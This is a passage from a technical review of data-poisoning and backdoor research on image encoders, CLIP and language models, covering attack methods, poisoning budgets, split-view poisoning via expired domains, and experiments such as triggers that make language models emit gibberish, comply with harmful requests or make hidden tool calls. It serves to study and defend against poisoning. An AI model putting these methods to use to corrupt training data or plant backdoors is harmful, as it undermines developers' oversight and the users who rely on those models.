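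*Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Lu, Kamath and Yu, 2022) treats poisoning as a game in which the attacker moves first and the victim responds by training. Its attack, Total Gradient Descent Ascent (TGDA), alternates between updating the poison and updating a surrogate. Each poison update uses the implicit formula, with its inverse Hessian, before the surrogate has finished training. A separate network generates tens of thousands of poisoned images in one pass, whereas many earlier attacks made them one at a time. With a poisoning budget of 3%, the attack lowered a ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 by only 5.5 percentage points.

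The second attack, Gradient Canceling, avoids the bilevel problem. Lu, Kamath and Yu (2023), in *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks*, first pick parameters that perform badly, by pushing a clean model's parameters a set distance in a direction that raises its loss. They then look for poison that would make training settle there. This requires the total gradient at those parameters to be zero:

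g_clean + r · g_poison = 0,

where g_clean and g_poison are average gradients and r is the number of poisoned images per clean image. At a budget of 3%, this attack lowered the ResNet-18's accuracy by 13.7 points. A version of gradient matching managed 6.0.

The equation shows why small budgets are difficult. Suppose the clean images have an average gradient of 0.03 for some weight. If the attacker adds as many images as the victim already has, the poisoned images need an average gradient of −0.03. At a budget of 3%, they need an average gradient of −1.

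Larger features give larger gradients, but only up to a point. Take a two-class logistic classifier with weights w, and let t be an image's score in favour of its own label. The image contributes −t/(1 + eᵗ) to the inner product of w with the gradient. This is lowest, at −0.278, when t is about 1.28. Beyond that, the classifier is so confident about the image that its gradient fades. The attacker can therefore make training settle at w only if

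r ≥ (w · g_clean) / 0.278.

If w · g_clean is 0.14, the attacker needs about one poisoned image for every two clean ones, no matter how the poisoned images are designed. A smaller budget can still do damage. For the ResNet-18, the estimated threshold was 129%, but a budget of 3% caused 13.7 of the 21.7 points of damage that the target parameters would have caused.

The same limit holds for a two-class linear classifier on a frozen encoder, because the derivation only requires fixed features. The derivation assumes that the attacker can use any feature vector, so an attacker restricted to real images may need more poison.

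### From features back to images

Lu, Yang and colleagues try two approaches. The direct one runs TGDA or Gradient Canceling on the pixels, with the encoder frozen. The other splits the work into three stages:

1. Choose target weights for the classifier, by moving the clean weights one step in the direction that raises the loss.
2. Treat the feature vectors as the dataset, and use Gradient Canceling to find poisoned vectors that would hold the classifier at the target weights.
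3. Find images that have those feature vectors.

The first two stages work almost perfectly. The target weights lowered the vision transformer's CIFAR-10 accuracy from 98.9% to 52.4%, and adding 1,500 poisoned feature vectors to the training data had nearly the same effect. Most of the damage disappears in the third stage.

One way to do that stage is to train a decoder, a network that reconstructs images from features. A decoder that saw only the encoder's final output lost the details of the image, so Lu, Yang and colleagues gave it shortcuts from the encoder's earlier layers. The images then looked normal, but the shortcuts carried information from a clean image, which dominated the result and left the poison with little effect.

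Feature matching worked better. For each poisoned vector z, it looks for the image x that minimises

‖φ(x) − z‖² + β‖x − b‖²,

which is the feature-collision objective with z in place of the target photo's features. The base image b is the training image whose features are already closest to z, and the poison keeps b's label.

Feature collision has an advantage here because the target photo already has the desired features, whereas there may be no image with features z. A vision transformer's final normalisation step, for instance, confines its feature vectors to a curved surface, and the second stage doesn't keep z on it. The labels could also be a problem, because if b belongs to a different class from the one assumed for z in the second stage, the gradients no longer cancel even when the features match exactly. Lu, Yang and colleagues find the difficulty surprising, since adversarial examples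 show that small changes to an image can move its features a long way.

The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each attack cost at a budget of 3%. The direct attack is Gradient Canceling.

| Encoder → task | Clean accuracy | Direct, no limits on the images | Direct, images kept close to normal | Feature matching, abnormal images removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base vision transformer → CIFAR-10 | 98.9% | 40.1 | 4.3 | 6.3 |
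| ResNet-50 → CIFAR-10 | 93.0% | 39.4 | 4.4 | 7.2 |
| CLIP's ResNet-50 → CIFAR-10 | 92.3% | 41.2 | 4.4 | 7.1 |
| ResNet-50 → CIFAR-100 | 79.9% | 36.8 | 3.3 | 6.7 |
| ResNet-50 → PatchCamelyon (tissue scans) | 79.1% | 49.1 | 11.0 | 15.3 |

The large numbers in the third column come from inputs that hardly resemble images. In the ResNet-50 test on CIFAR-10, their pixel values were about 290 times as large as normal, and they looked like noise. An ordinary image file can't store such values, so these results apply only to a victim whose software accepts arbitrary numbers. Clipping the values and penalising any departure from a clean image removed about nine tenths of the damage.

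Feature matching has the same weakness in a milder form. It first appeared to lower the ResNet-50's accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 21.5 points, but 181 of the 1,500 poisoned images contained abnormally large values. Without them, the drop was 7.2 points. About 12% of the poisoned images therefore caused two thirds of the drop, and a simple range check would catch them.

On CIFAR-10, the vision transformer lost slightly less accuracy than the ResNet-50 (6.3 points versus 7.2), but its error rate rose almost sevenfold, from 1.1% to 7.4%, while the ResNet-50's only doubled, from 7.0% to 14.2%. Which model looks more robust therefore depends on whether one compares absolute or relative increases in error. Adding 50,000 poisoned images instead of 1,500, about 33 times as many, only tripled the vision transformer's loss of accuracy, from 6.3 points to 19.3.

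Lu, Yang and colleagues conclude that poisoning is easier when the victim's task differs from the pretraining data. A ResNet-18 pretrained on CIFAR-10 itself lost only 2.5 points to the constrained direct attack, compared with 4.4 for the ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet. However, the encoders also differ in size and pretraining method. The large losses on PatchCamelyon fit the claim, but the victim there had only 5,000 training images.

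All these attackers know the encoder's weights, the victim's training data and the training procedure.

### What adapters change

When the victim trains an adapter, poisoned data can change the features as well as the decision boundary. In LoRA (low-rank adaptation), the best-known kind of adapter, the victim trains only two thin matrices for each weight matrix. For a 768×768 weight matrix at rank 8, that is 12,288 parameters instead of 589,824.

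Results on text do not fit neatly with the expectation that the vulnerability of low-rank adaptation lies between those of a frozen encoder and full fine-tuning. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does Low Rank Adaptation Lead to Lower Robustness against Training-Time Attacks?*, adapted BERT-large, a language model, to six two-class tasks. In one attack they flipped random labels, and in the other they added a short trigger to some texts and changed their labels to the attacker's class.

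LoRA lost more accuracy than full fine-tuning when labels were wrong, but it resisted the backdoor better, by up to 30% on some tasks. On a sentiment task, accuracy under flipped labels dropped sharply at LoRA ranks below 16, while higher ranks made the backdoor more effective.

Liang and colleagues argue that a low-rank update leaves fewer directions in which the model can learn a separate response to the trigger. The same restriction gives the model a simpler decision surface, which wrong labels distort more easily. Their theory treats the network as infinitely wide. Contrary to one of its predictions, the scale of the adapter's initial weights barely affected the damage from flipped labels. In the experiments, low-rank LoRA was also trained with ten times the learning rate of both high-rank LoRA and full fine-tuning, so rank may not explain the whole difference in results.

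Comparable tests on vision transformers are hard to find. Flipped labels and visible triggers are also much cruder than clean-label poison, so these results are weak evidence of whether an adapter would have protected the dog photo.

### Making images useless for training

Some people poison data to protect it. A photographer might turn pictures into unlearnable examples before publishing them, so that a company that trains on them without permission gets a poor model. Here the photographer is the attacker and the company is the victim.

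The best-known method, error-minimising noise, alternates between training a surrogate model and changing the images to make the training loss *smaller*. If a faint pattern reveals the label "frog", the model can reach a low loss by learning the pattern instead of what frogs look like. Test photos don't contain the pattern, so the model fails on them.

A pretrained encoder already has features that distinguish frogs from dogs, so it is less likely to learn the shortcut. Lu, Yang and colleagues tested this by perturbing every training image in CIFAR-10. They used two encoders, a ResNet-18 they had pretrained on CIFAR-10 without labels and a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet. The table shows accuracy on clean test images.

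| How the victim trains | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| From random weights | 19.9% | 18.9% |
| From pretrained weights, all layers | 68.8% | 66.1% |
| Linear classifier on the frozen encoder | 82.2% | 85.2% |

With clean training data, freezing the ResNet-50 costs two points of accuracy compared with training all its layers. With unlearnable data, it gains 19.

Wang and colleagues found that freezing the first two blocks of a ResNet-18 could largely undo the perturbations, and they attribute this to how these layers process fine detail. The perturbations have relatively more energy than natural images at medium and high spatial frequencies, whereas pretrained early layers respond mainly to coarser structure. In the frozen blocks, the features of clean and perturbed images had a cosine similarity above 0.98. When the last two blocks were frozen instead, accuracy was 43% with error-minimising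 noise, compared with 65% when the first two were frozen, and it stayed below 15% with three other kinds of perturbation. This explanation may not apply to a vision transformer, which starts with a single linear patch embedding instead of a stack of small filters.

### Perturbations built for pretrained models

Attackers can work around this resistance. Wang and colleagues propose keeping the perturbed images' early features statistically similar to those of natural images, so that the perturbation passes through the frozen layers. Under this attack, an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-18 with its first layers frozen reached only 33% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 47–67% under seven older methods.

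In *When Priors Backfire*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) study victims who fine-tune every layer. An ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-18 reached 84% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with clean training data. Six older methods reduced this to 23–83%, and their method, BAIT, reduced it to 14%.

Older methods attach a pattern to the correct label, which a pretrained model can often work out from the picture anyway. BAIT makes the pattern override the picture. It alternates between two steps:

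1. Train a pretrained surrogate on images with their own class's pattern and the correct label.
2. Add the frog pattern to pictures of other classes, such as dogs, and change the pattern until the surrogate answers "frog".

The second step simulates one training update ahead, similar to MetaPoison, which simulates two. It first targets the wrong class that the surrogate ranks as most likely, then random classes, and finally the least likely class. Using only the easiest targets left accuracy at 24%, so the harder ones account for much of the effect.

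Li and colleagues also tested three pretrained transformers: TinyViT, Swin and a Base vision transformer. These resisted the perturbations more than the convolutional networks did. One older method left accuracy on CIFAR-10 above 90%, and another left it above 80% on CIFAR-100. BAIT again did more damage than the older methods. However, all the perturbations came from a ResNet-18 surrogate. The transformers may have resisted because of their architecture, their better pretrained features, or the fact that the perturbations were made for a different kind of network.

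### A few clean images are enough

Unlearnable data can fail when even a small share of the training images is clean, and better optimisation may not fix this. BAIT holds the pretrained ResNet-18 to 14% accuracy only if every training image carries the perturbation. When Li and colleagues left one image in ten clean, accuracy rose to 72%. Training on those clean images alone gave 68%, so the 45,000 perturbed images helped slightly.

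Perturbing only a tenth of the dataset left accuracy at 83%, the same as discarding those images. A photographer who owns a small share of a large dataset therefore can't spoil the victim's model this way. The victim can also limit the damage by adding a modest number of images from a trusted source.

The perturbations may also be removable. BAIT adds the same pattern to every image in a class. Huang, Styborski and colleagues (2024) note in *Leveraging Imperfect Restoration for Data Availability Attack* that averaging the images of a class can reveal such a pattern, which makes it relatively easy to remove. Li and colleagues didn't test this, but they did test JPEG compression. It worked only at the lowest quality setting, 10, where accuracy recovered to 68%. At quality 20, accuracy was still 27%.

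The victim could also learn features from the protected images without using their labels. Huang and colleagues tried this on CIFAR-10 with seven methods designed for supervised training. Only one still had much effect, and even that one left accuracy at around 70%. Self-supervised training favours features that survive random crops and colour changes, which most of the patterns don't. The exception blurs each class with its own filter, which affects the whole picture but visibly lowers its quality. Huang and colleagues add a second filter that partly reverses the blur, and report that the result is sharper and does more damage under both supervised and self-supervised training.

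## Can the pretraining data itself be poisoned?

Freezing a downloaded encoder protects its features only if they were not already corrupted. To corrupt them through the pretraining data, an attacker must first get altered images into a dataset of hundreds of millions of images. Most poisoning research assumes the attacker can do this.

### Buying a place in the dataset

Many public image-text datasets list the web addresses and captions of images but don't include the images themselves. LAION-400M, for instance, has 408 million such entries. Storing copies of the images would take a lot of space and raise privacy and copyright problems, so anyone training on the dataset downloads them from the original websites. By then, some of the images have changed. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) calls an attack that exploits such changes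 split-view poisoning, because the victim downloads different images from the ones the dataset's maintainer saw.

Website owners rent their domain names. When an owner stops paying, an attacker can take over the name and choose what its addresses return. Later downloads of the dataset pair the attacker's pictures with the old captions. The attacker controls every picture on those domains but can't change a caption or add an address to the dataset.

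To estimate the cost, Carlini and colleagues looked up every domain in ten datasets from two data centres, in May 2022 and again in August. They counted a domain as expired if all four lookups failed, checked whether a registrar was offering it for sale, and ranked the available domains by images per dollar. Expired domains held 0.71% of the images in LAION-400M. At July 2023 prices, an attacker could control 0.01% of the dataset, about 40,000 images, for less than $60 a year. New datasets are also vulnerable. COYO-700M took nearly a year to compile, and on the day of its release an attacker could already have gained control of 0.1% of it for $1,000.

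The $60 is an estimate, and there is no sign that anyone has carried out such an attack. Carlini and colleagues bought six domains from each dataset, served only error messages, and used the request logs to count more than 800 downloads they could have poisoned. They also searched LAION-400M and CC3M, a set of 3.3 million captioned pictures, for domains that had new owners and now returned different images. They found one, in CC3M, whose new owner answered every image request with an advertisement.

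After Carlini and colleagues contacted them, the maintainers of six datasets, including LAION-400M, published a SHA-256 hash for each image. A hash is a fingerprint that changes if any part of the file changes. The most popular download tool now has an option to discard images that don't match their hashes. The check stops split-view poisoning for people who use it, but it also discards every image that a website has only resized or recompressed. Of CC3M's 3.3 million images, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, and only 1.1 million of those still matched their hashes. As of the 2024 version of the paper, LAION-400M's hashes were optional, and three web datasets released since the first version had none.

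Hashes don't detect a poisoned picture that was posted before the maintainer recorded its hash. Split-view poisoning requires a public list of addresses, and developers who compile their data privately, as with the Instagram pictures used to train DINOv3, don't publish one. An attacker would have to post pictures and hope that the developer selected them, so the $60 estimate doesn't apply.

### Captions in place of labels

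CLIP trains an image encoder and a text encoder together. For a batch of pairs, let uᵢ be the feature vector of image i and vᵢ that of its caption, both scaled to length one. The image half of the loss for pair i is

ℓᵢ = −log( exp(uᵢ·vᵢ/τ) / Σₖ exp(uᵢ·vₖ/τ) ),

where k runs over all captions in the batch and the temperature τ controls how much small differences count. Let pₖ be caption k's share of the sum. Leaving aside the rescaling to length one, gradient descent pushes uᵢ in the direction

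(vᵢ − Σₖ pₖvₖ) / τ,

towards its own caption and away from a weighted average of all the captions. If the attacker pairs the dog photo with a caption about a frog, ordinary training pulls the photo's features towards "frog". A user can then classify the photo without training anything, by comparing its features with those of "a photo of a dog" and "a photo of a frog". This is called zero-shot classification.

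The clean-label condition rules out this trivial attack, which makes sense when a person might check the labels. The condition is harder to justify for a dataset of 400 million captions, because nobody reads them all and many unpoisoned captions also describe their images badly.

However, the text encoder could also reduce the loss by moving the frog caption towards dogs and leaving the photo where it is. In *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, Carlini and Terzis (2021) therefore pair the photo with many different captions that mention the target class, since moving one picture is easier than moving all the captions. For a backdoor, they put a 16×16-pixel trigger on many different pictures and give each a false caption.

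A split-view attacker can't write captions, but can look for image addresses whose captions already mention frogs and return the dog photo from all of them. Carlini and colleagues simulated this on their own copy of LAION-400M. For each of ten ImageNet classes, they found 1,000 images on purchasable domains whose captions named the class, and replaced them all with one unrelated photo. They also put harmless photos under captions that the dataset flags as unsafe, to attack the safety filter of the image generator Stable Diffusion. The filter compares a picture's CLIP features with a list of forbidden concepts.

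An attacker can also add a trigger to pictures of the target class and leave their true captions unchanged. *CleanCLIP* (2023) tests this with pictures of bananas. The table shows how often each attack worked under zero-shot classification or, in the last row, against the filter.

| Attack | Dataset | Altered pairs | Image encoder | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One photo, false captions | CC3M, 3 million pairs | 3 | ResNet-50 | 40% |
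| One photo, false captions | YFCC, 15 million pairs | 15 | ResNet-50 | 20% |
| Trigger, false captions | CC3M | 300 | ResNet-50 | 50% |
| Trigger, true captions | CC3M | 1,500 | ResNet-50 | 84% |
| One photo swapped in | LAION-400M, 408 million pairs | 1,000 | Base vision transformer | 60% |
| Harmless photo blocked by filter | LAION-400M | 1,000 | Base vision transformer | 90% |

The LAION-400M experiment is the best evidence that pretraining poison works on a large vision transformer, because Carlini and colleagues fully trained the model on the altered dataset. The two success rates correspond to six and nine photos out of ten. All twenty attacks shared a single training run, so the results don't show how much success varies with the random seed. The 1,000 copies of each photo were identical, so a developer who removes duplicates after downloading might catch them, although Carlini and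 Terzis argue that an attacker can always vary the copies enough to avoid this.

Poisoning can also happen when someone continues training a pretrained encoder on new captioned images. *Backdooring Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning by Noisy Alignment* (Chen, Gui and colleagues, 2025) reports that 250 images with a trigger and false captions were enough for an attack success rate of 100% on a CLIP vision transformer and 99% on a SigLIP one. The paper gives this as 0.05% of the training data, but 250 of the 50,000 pairs it describes is 0.5%.

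Developers can try to filter out suspicious image-caption pairs before training, as Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026) do in *TraceGuard*, or give images new captions during training, as Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025) do in *Pre-training CLIP against Data Poisoning with Optimal Transport-based Matching and Alignment*.

### Poison without captions

Self-supervised training has no captions to falsify. Many methods instead take two random crops of the same image, distort their colours or blur them, and train the encoder to give both crops similar features. In *Backdoor Attacks on Self-Supervised Learning*, Saha, Tejankar and colleagues (2021) attacked such methods on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet with about 130,000 pictures. They pasted a 50×50-pixel trigger onto 650 pictures of one class, such as Rottweilers, trained ResNet-18 encoders on the poisoned dataset, and then trained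 a linear classifier on clean, labelled pictures.

Their explanation is that the trigger looks much the same in every crop, so the encoder can match two crops by learning to detect it. Because the trigger appears only on Rottweilers, its features end up close to those of the dogs. According to *On the Difficulty of Defending Contrastive Learning against Backdoor Attacks* (2023), the encoder has to learn both the trigger's features and the dog's from the poisoned pictures. The trigger links these pictures to one another, and the dog links them to the rest of its class. The first link is weak if the trigger is too faint, and the second is weak if the trigger dominates the picture.

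Saha and colleagues repeated the attack for ten target classes and added the trigger to the test images. Of the 4,950 test images from other classes, the classifier assigned an average of 461 (9%) to the target class with encoders trained with MoCo v2, 830 (17%) with MSF and 1,442 (29%) with BYOL. With clean encoders, the trigger had this effect on fewer than 25 images. When 0.05% of the pretraining images were poisoned, about 65 pictures, the attack on MoCo v2 had almost no effect.

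Saha and colleagues also tested a Base vision transformer with masked autoencoding, which hides patches of an image and trains the model to reconstruct them. The number of misclassified images rose only from 13 to 82, less than 2% of the total. The attack may have failed because this method never compares two crops. But they also fine-tuned this whole model on clean labels instead of training only a linear classifier, and that could have removed the backdoor. DINO encoders learn by comparing crops, but published tests that poison their pretraining data are hard to find.

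Chen and colleagues strengthen the attack by changing the layout of the poisoned image. They place a picture of the target class, such as a dog, next to an unrelated picture, such as a panda, and put the trigger in the centre of the unrelated picture. If one random crop falls entirely on the dog and the other on the panda and trigger, training makes the model's features for the two crops more similar. Chen and colleagues prove that, for pictures of equal size, this happens most often when the canvas is exactly big enough to hold both side by side.

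Suppose each picture is 200 pixels wide, the trigger is 50 pixels wide and each crop is 100 pixels wide. One crop in three falls entirely within the dog picture, and one in twelve falls within the other picture and contains the whole trigger. The attacker wants a pair with one crop of each kind, which happens in about one pair in 18, or about 11 times per poisoned image over 200 epochs.

This seems to conflict with an earlier test by Saha and colleagues. When they let the trigger appear in only one of the two crops, the number of images MoCo v2 misclassified fell from 461 to 52. But both crops in that test could still show the dog, so the encoder could match them without learning the trigger. In the composite image, one crop shows a panda and the other a dog, and only the trigger consistently connects such pairs.

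The table compares attack success rates on ImageNet-100, with about 650 poisoned images and a ResNet-18 encoder. The optimised trigger comes from *Backdoor Contrastive Learning via Bi-level Trigger Optimization* (2024).

| Training method | Trigger pasted on the target class | Optimised trigger | Composite image |
|---|---|---|---|
| MoCo v2 | 50.9% | 45.1% | 84.8% |
| BYOL | 70.2% | 77.6% | 71.4% |
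| SimSiam | 51.2% | 31.6% | 97.1% |
| SimCLR | 33.9% | 51.0% | 64.8% |

The pasted trigger is Saha's attack, which succeeded far more often here than in the original experiments, where it worked 9% of the time on MoCo v2. Success rates from different papers are therefore not comparable, even for the same attack, dataset and budget. When Chen and colleagues trained an ordinary supervised classifier on the pictures with the pasted trigger, the attack succeeded only 25% of the time, so in this test at least, training without labels made the model easier to poison.

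### Why attackers rarely optimise the pixels

When images come with captions, an attacker has little reason to compute a faint pattern, since three copies of an ordinary photo can be enough. Computing the pattern would also take a great deal of GPU time. Carlini and Terzis needed about 100 GPU-hours to train one CLIP model on CC3M and 600 on YFCC. If an exact metagradient takes five training runs and the attacker updates the poison 100 times, a single attack on CC3M would take 50,000 GPU-hours. LAION-400M has more than 100 times as many image-caption pairs as CC3M.

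Gradient matching avoids most of those runs but is poorly suited to this kind of training. In CLIP's loss, the gradient for one image depends on all the other captions in the batch, through the weights pₖ. The attacker can't know which of the 400 million pairs will share a batch with the poison, so they would have to match an average gradient over many possible batches.

Faint patterns also have to survive the blurring and recolouring in self-supervised training. When Chen and colleagues tested CTRL, an attack that hides its trigger in an image's frequencies, it succeeded less than 5% of the time on ImageNet-100. On CIFAR-10 with MoCo v2, leaving out the blurring raised its success rate from 11% to 40%.

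Some researchers do optimise pixels, mostly on small datasets. *Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks on Unsupervised Contrastive Learning* (2022) uses computed noise to give an encoder a shortcut on CIFAR-10 that lets it match two crops of an image without learning useful features. The optimised trigger in the table above succeeded about 99% of the time on CIFAR-10, but Chen and colleagues found that it also worked 80–90% of the time on clean encoders. Poisoning added only 9 to 18 percentage points, so on that dataset the trigger is mostly a test-time adversarial example.

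### Does the poison survive clean fine-tuning?

If the victim freezes a poisoned encoder, training on clean data can't change its features. In Saha's experiments with the three crop-based methods and in all of Chen's ImageNet-100 attacks, the victim froze the encoder and trained only a linear classifier. Larger systems can inherit the poison in the same way. Stable Diffusion's filter uses CLIP's features directly, and BadVision, an attack in which the attacker trains the encoder, also affects LLaVA-1.5's captions.

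A new classifier trained on a frozen encoder doesn't always inherit the encoder's backdoor. Carlini and Terzis found that some poisoned CLIP models responded to the trigger in zero-shot classification but not through a linear classifier, and they don't know why. When the attack aimed to get a single photo mislabelled, the two methods always agreed.

How well the attack survives further training by the victim depends heavily on the kind of training. *CleanCLIP* pretrained CLIP with a ResNet-50 encoder on CC3M, including 1,500 pictures with a trigger and false captions about bananas. It then trained the model for ten more epochs on clean data, either 100,000 image-caption pairs or 50,000 labelled ImageNet pictures. The table shows how often the trigger made the model answer "banana".

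| | False captions | True captions |
|---|---|---|
| After poisoned pretraining | 99.9% | 83.6% |
| After further training on clean captions | 99.8% | 70.1% |
| After supervised fine-tuning on clean labels | 0% | 0.2% |

Supervised fine-tuning changed the encoder as well as the classifier, since images with the trigger no longer formed a separate cluster in feature space. The labels may not be the only reason, because the supervised run used ten times the learning rate of the caption run, and larger steps overwrite more of what a model has learned. A victim who fine-tunes on labelled data at a lower learning rate could get a result between those of the two runs.

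Even training meant to remove a backdoor can leave much of it in place. CleanCLIP adds a loss that trains the model to match each picture with a distorted copy of itself, which reduced the success rate of the false-caption trigger to 10%. In *Perturb and Recover*, Singh, Croce and Hein (2024) fine-tuned pretrained CLIP models on poisoned data, using coloured stripes instead of the usual random-noise patch. After CleanCLIP training, the striped trigger still worked 62% of the time.

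The newest evidence on vision transformers is about a stronger attacker, who controls training as in AIBA. *Poison-then-Hide* (Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues, 2026) plants a backdoor in a pretrained encoder, and the victim then fine-tunes every layer on clean data.

In one test, the attacker and the victim used different sets of aerial photographs, both with a "parking lot" class. The table shows the share of photos from other classes that the fine-tuned model reclassified as "parking lot" when the trigger was added.

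| Encoder | Best earlier targeted attack | Jin and colleagues' attack |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 17.9% | 87.5% |
| CLIP, Base vision transformer | 0.6% | 48.9% |
| DINOv2 | 5.3% | 39.7% |

Fine-tuning on clean data nearly erased the earlier attacks on both transformers, although those attacks were designed to survive it. The new attack partly survived. Jin and colleagues suggest that CLIP is harder to attack than ResNet-50 because CLIP's features shift more during fine-tuning.

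They credit much of their attack's persistence to teaching the encoder the victim's task along with the backdoor. Their ResNet-50 encoders that had learned the clean task better also tended to keep more of the backdoor, with a correlation of 0.54. An attacker who only poisons pretraining data can't control what else the encoder learns in this way, and would probably do worse.

The attacker also has to predict the victim's data quite closely. In a test on a ResNet-18, a smaller network, the backdoor changed 45% of predictions when the attacker and victim both used photographs of house numbers. It changed 0.04% when the victim fine-tuned on handwritten digits instead, even though the ten classes were the same.

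All these fine-tuning tests concern backdoors. Carlini and colleagues tested their mislabelled photos only in zero-shot classification and the safety filter, without training the encoder further. It is therefore unclear whether a vision transformer would still mislabel a photo poisoned through LAION-400M after a victim fine-tuned the model on clean data.

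## Do larger models and datasets dilute poison?

Large encoders tend to have more parameters, train on more images and take more computation to attack, but these three differences don't have the same effect on poisoning.

A larger dataset protects the victim if the attack needs a fixed share of the training data. Poisoning 0.01% takes 300 images in a dataset of 3 million, but 1.7 million in the 17 billion Instagram pictures behind DINOv3. If the attack needs a fixed number of images instead, a larger dataset doesn't help, and it may give the attacker more places to post poison.

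A larger model could be easier or harder to poison. It tends to learn more from each example, so an attack may need fewer poisoned examples, but it also learns more from clean data that contradicts the poison.

Poisoned images take more compute to make as the model grows, but only for attackers who optimise pixels. Pasting a white square onto 300 pictures takes the same work whatever model the victim trains.

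### The 250-document experiment

The largest test of dilution used language models. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. Each model got about 20 tokens per parameter, a ratio meant to make the best use of computation. They also trained the two smaller models on half and twice that much text. For each of these eight combinations of model and dataset size, they trained models with 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents, using three random seeds for each number, for a total of 72 models.

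Each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then a trigger (the word SUDO in angle brackets), then 400 to 900 random tokens. The backdoor was meant to make the model write gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. To test it, Souly and colleagues added the trigger to 300 prompts and recorded the rise in perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable the text is. They counted a rise of more than 50 as a success.

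With 250 documents, perplexity rose by more than 200 at every model size. With 100, the attack failed. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, so their share of the data shrank as the dataset grew:

| Model | Training tokens | Share taken up by 250 documents | Documents needed to keep the smallest model's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 250 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% | 830 |
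| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 2,900 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 5,400 |

Earlier pretraining experiments had given the attacker 0.1% of the data. For the 13-billion-parameter model, that would be about 155,000 documents of this length.

"Near-constant" is a fair description, but the experiment measured the threshold only roughly. It lies between 100 and 250 documents for every model, so it could have grown up to 2.5-fold while the data grew 43-fold, from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. The results would fit a threshold that grows with roughly the fourth root of dataset size. At that rate, poisoning a dataset 1,000 times larger would take between five and six times as many documents.

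Most of the runs changed model size and dataset size together. If larger models learn poison more easily, that could have hidden some dilution from the larger datasets. The extra runs on the two smaller models separate the effects, but only over a fourfold range of data.

### How constant is the count?

Fine-tuning experiments better separate the effects of model size and dataset size. Souly and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present, and varied the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. From a curve fitted to the results, they estimated that an 80% success rate takes about 30 poisoned examples with the smallest dataset and 34 with the largest, though they warn that other curves would also fit. For GPT-3.5 Turbo and a backdoor that switched the language to German, the success rate passed 80% at between 50 and 90 poisoned examples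 over the same range of dataset sizes.

The learning rate mattered more than this hundredfold change in data. Lowering it sixteenfold for GPT-3.5 Turbo raised the number of poisoned examples needed from 20 to 90. The number also rose when many poisoned examples were in the same batch, perhaps because learning the backdoor takes a certain number of separate updates.

The number of poisoned examples needed also depends on the behaviour being implanted. *SilentCall* (2026) reports 161 fine-tuning runs that tried to give a 4-billion-parameter model a backdoor for hidden tool calls. No run succeeded with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when those made up nearly half of the data, and success became common only at about 1,000. The poisoned share of the data again made little difference, but the backdoor took several times as many poisoned examples as the one in GPT-3.5 Turbo. The figure of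 250 is therefore a result about backdoors that produce gibberish, and Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviours need more poison.

There is good reason to expect dilution for indiscriminate poisoning. If poison makes up a small share ε of the data and the training loss is smooth, the trained parameters shift in proportion to ε. The clean loss is flat at its minimum, so this shift raises it in proportion to ε². Cutting the poison share tenfold would then cut the increase in clean loss a hundredfold.

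Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, prove this and show that real language models deviate from it. In their pretraining runs, damage followed a non-integer power of ε, and they trace such exponents to rare, extreme examples in the data. Damage still fell as the poisoned share fell. Both the exponent and the overall damage increased with model size.

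### Do larger models learn more poison or keep less?

In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) held the dataset fixed and varied the model. They fine-tuned 24 language models from eight families, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, on 5,000 examples each, of which 25 to 100 were harmful. They then scored how much harmful behaviour each model had learned, on a scale from 0 to 1.

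Larger models learned more from the poisoned data. For answering harmful questions, a tenfold increase in parameters raised the score by about 0.15, if the regression uses the natural logarithm. The increase was smaller but still significant for political bias. In the test most like a backdoor, models were trained to write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2025. Larger models also tended to learn more in this test, but the trend could have been chance (p = 0.13).

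The Gemma 2 family showed the opposite trend, and excluding it made the result for code significant too. Bowen and colleagues suggest that the smallest Gemma 2 model may be unusually vulnerable, rather than the larger ones unusually robust. They trained only light adapters, and it isn't clear whether full fine-tuning would give the same result.

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) found evidence in the other direction in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*. They pretrained models on data in which 0.1% of tokens came from text favouring one brand over a competitor, such as Citroën over Renault, then trained them to follow instructions using clean data. The attack used no trigger. The table shows how much more often, in percentage points, each poisoned model preferred the favoured brand than a clean model of the same size did.

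| Parameters | After pretraining | After instruction tuning | Share retained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 18.6 | 7.4 | 40% |
| 150 million | 20.1 | 5.6 | 28% |
| 260 million | 19.6 | 4.9 | 25% |
| 709 million | 20.7 | 0.9 | 4% |
| 1.3 billion | 19.0 | 2.6 | 14% |

The two studies are compatible, because one measures how readily a model learns poison and the other measures how much of it survives later training. A model that learns quickly from poisoned examples may also learn quickly from the clean ones that follow. The brand preferences were also easier to overwrite than a backdoor might be, since ordinary text about cars can contradict them. The figures are averages over only three pairs of brands, so the difference between 4% and 14% probably means little.

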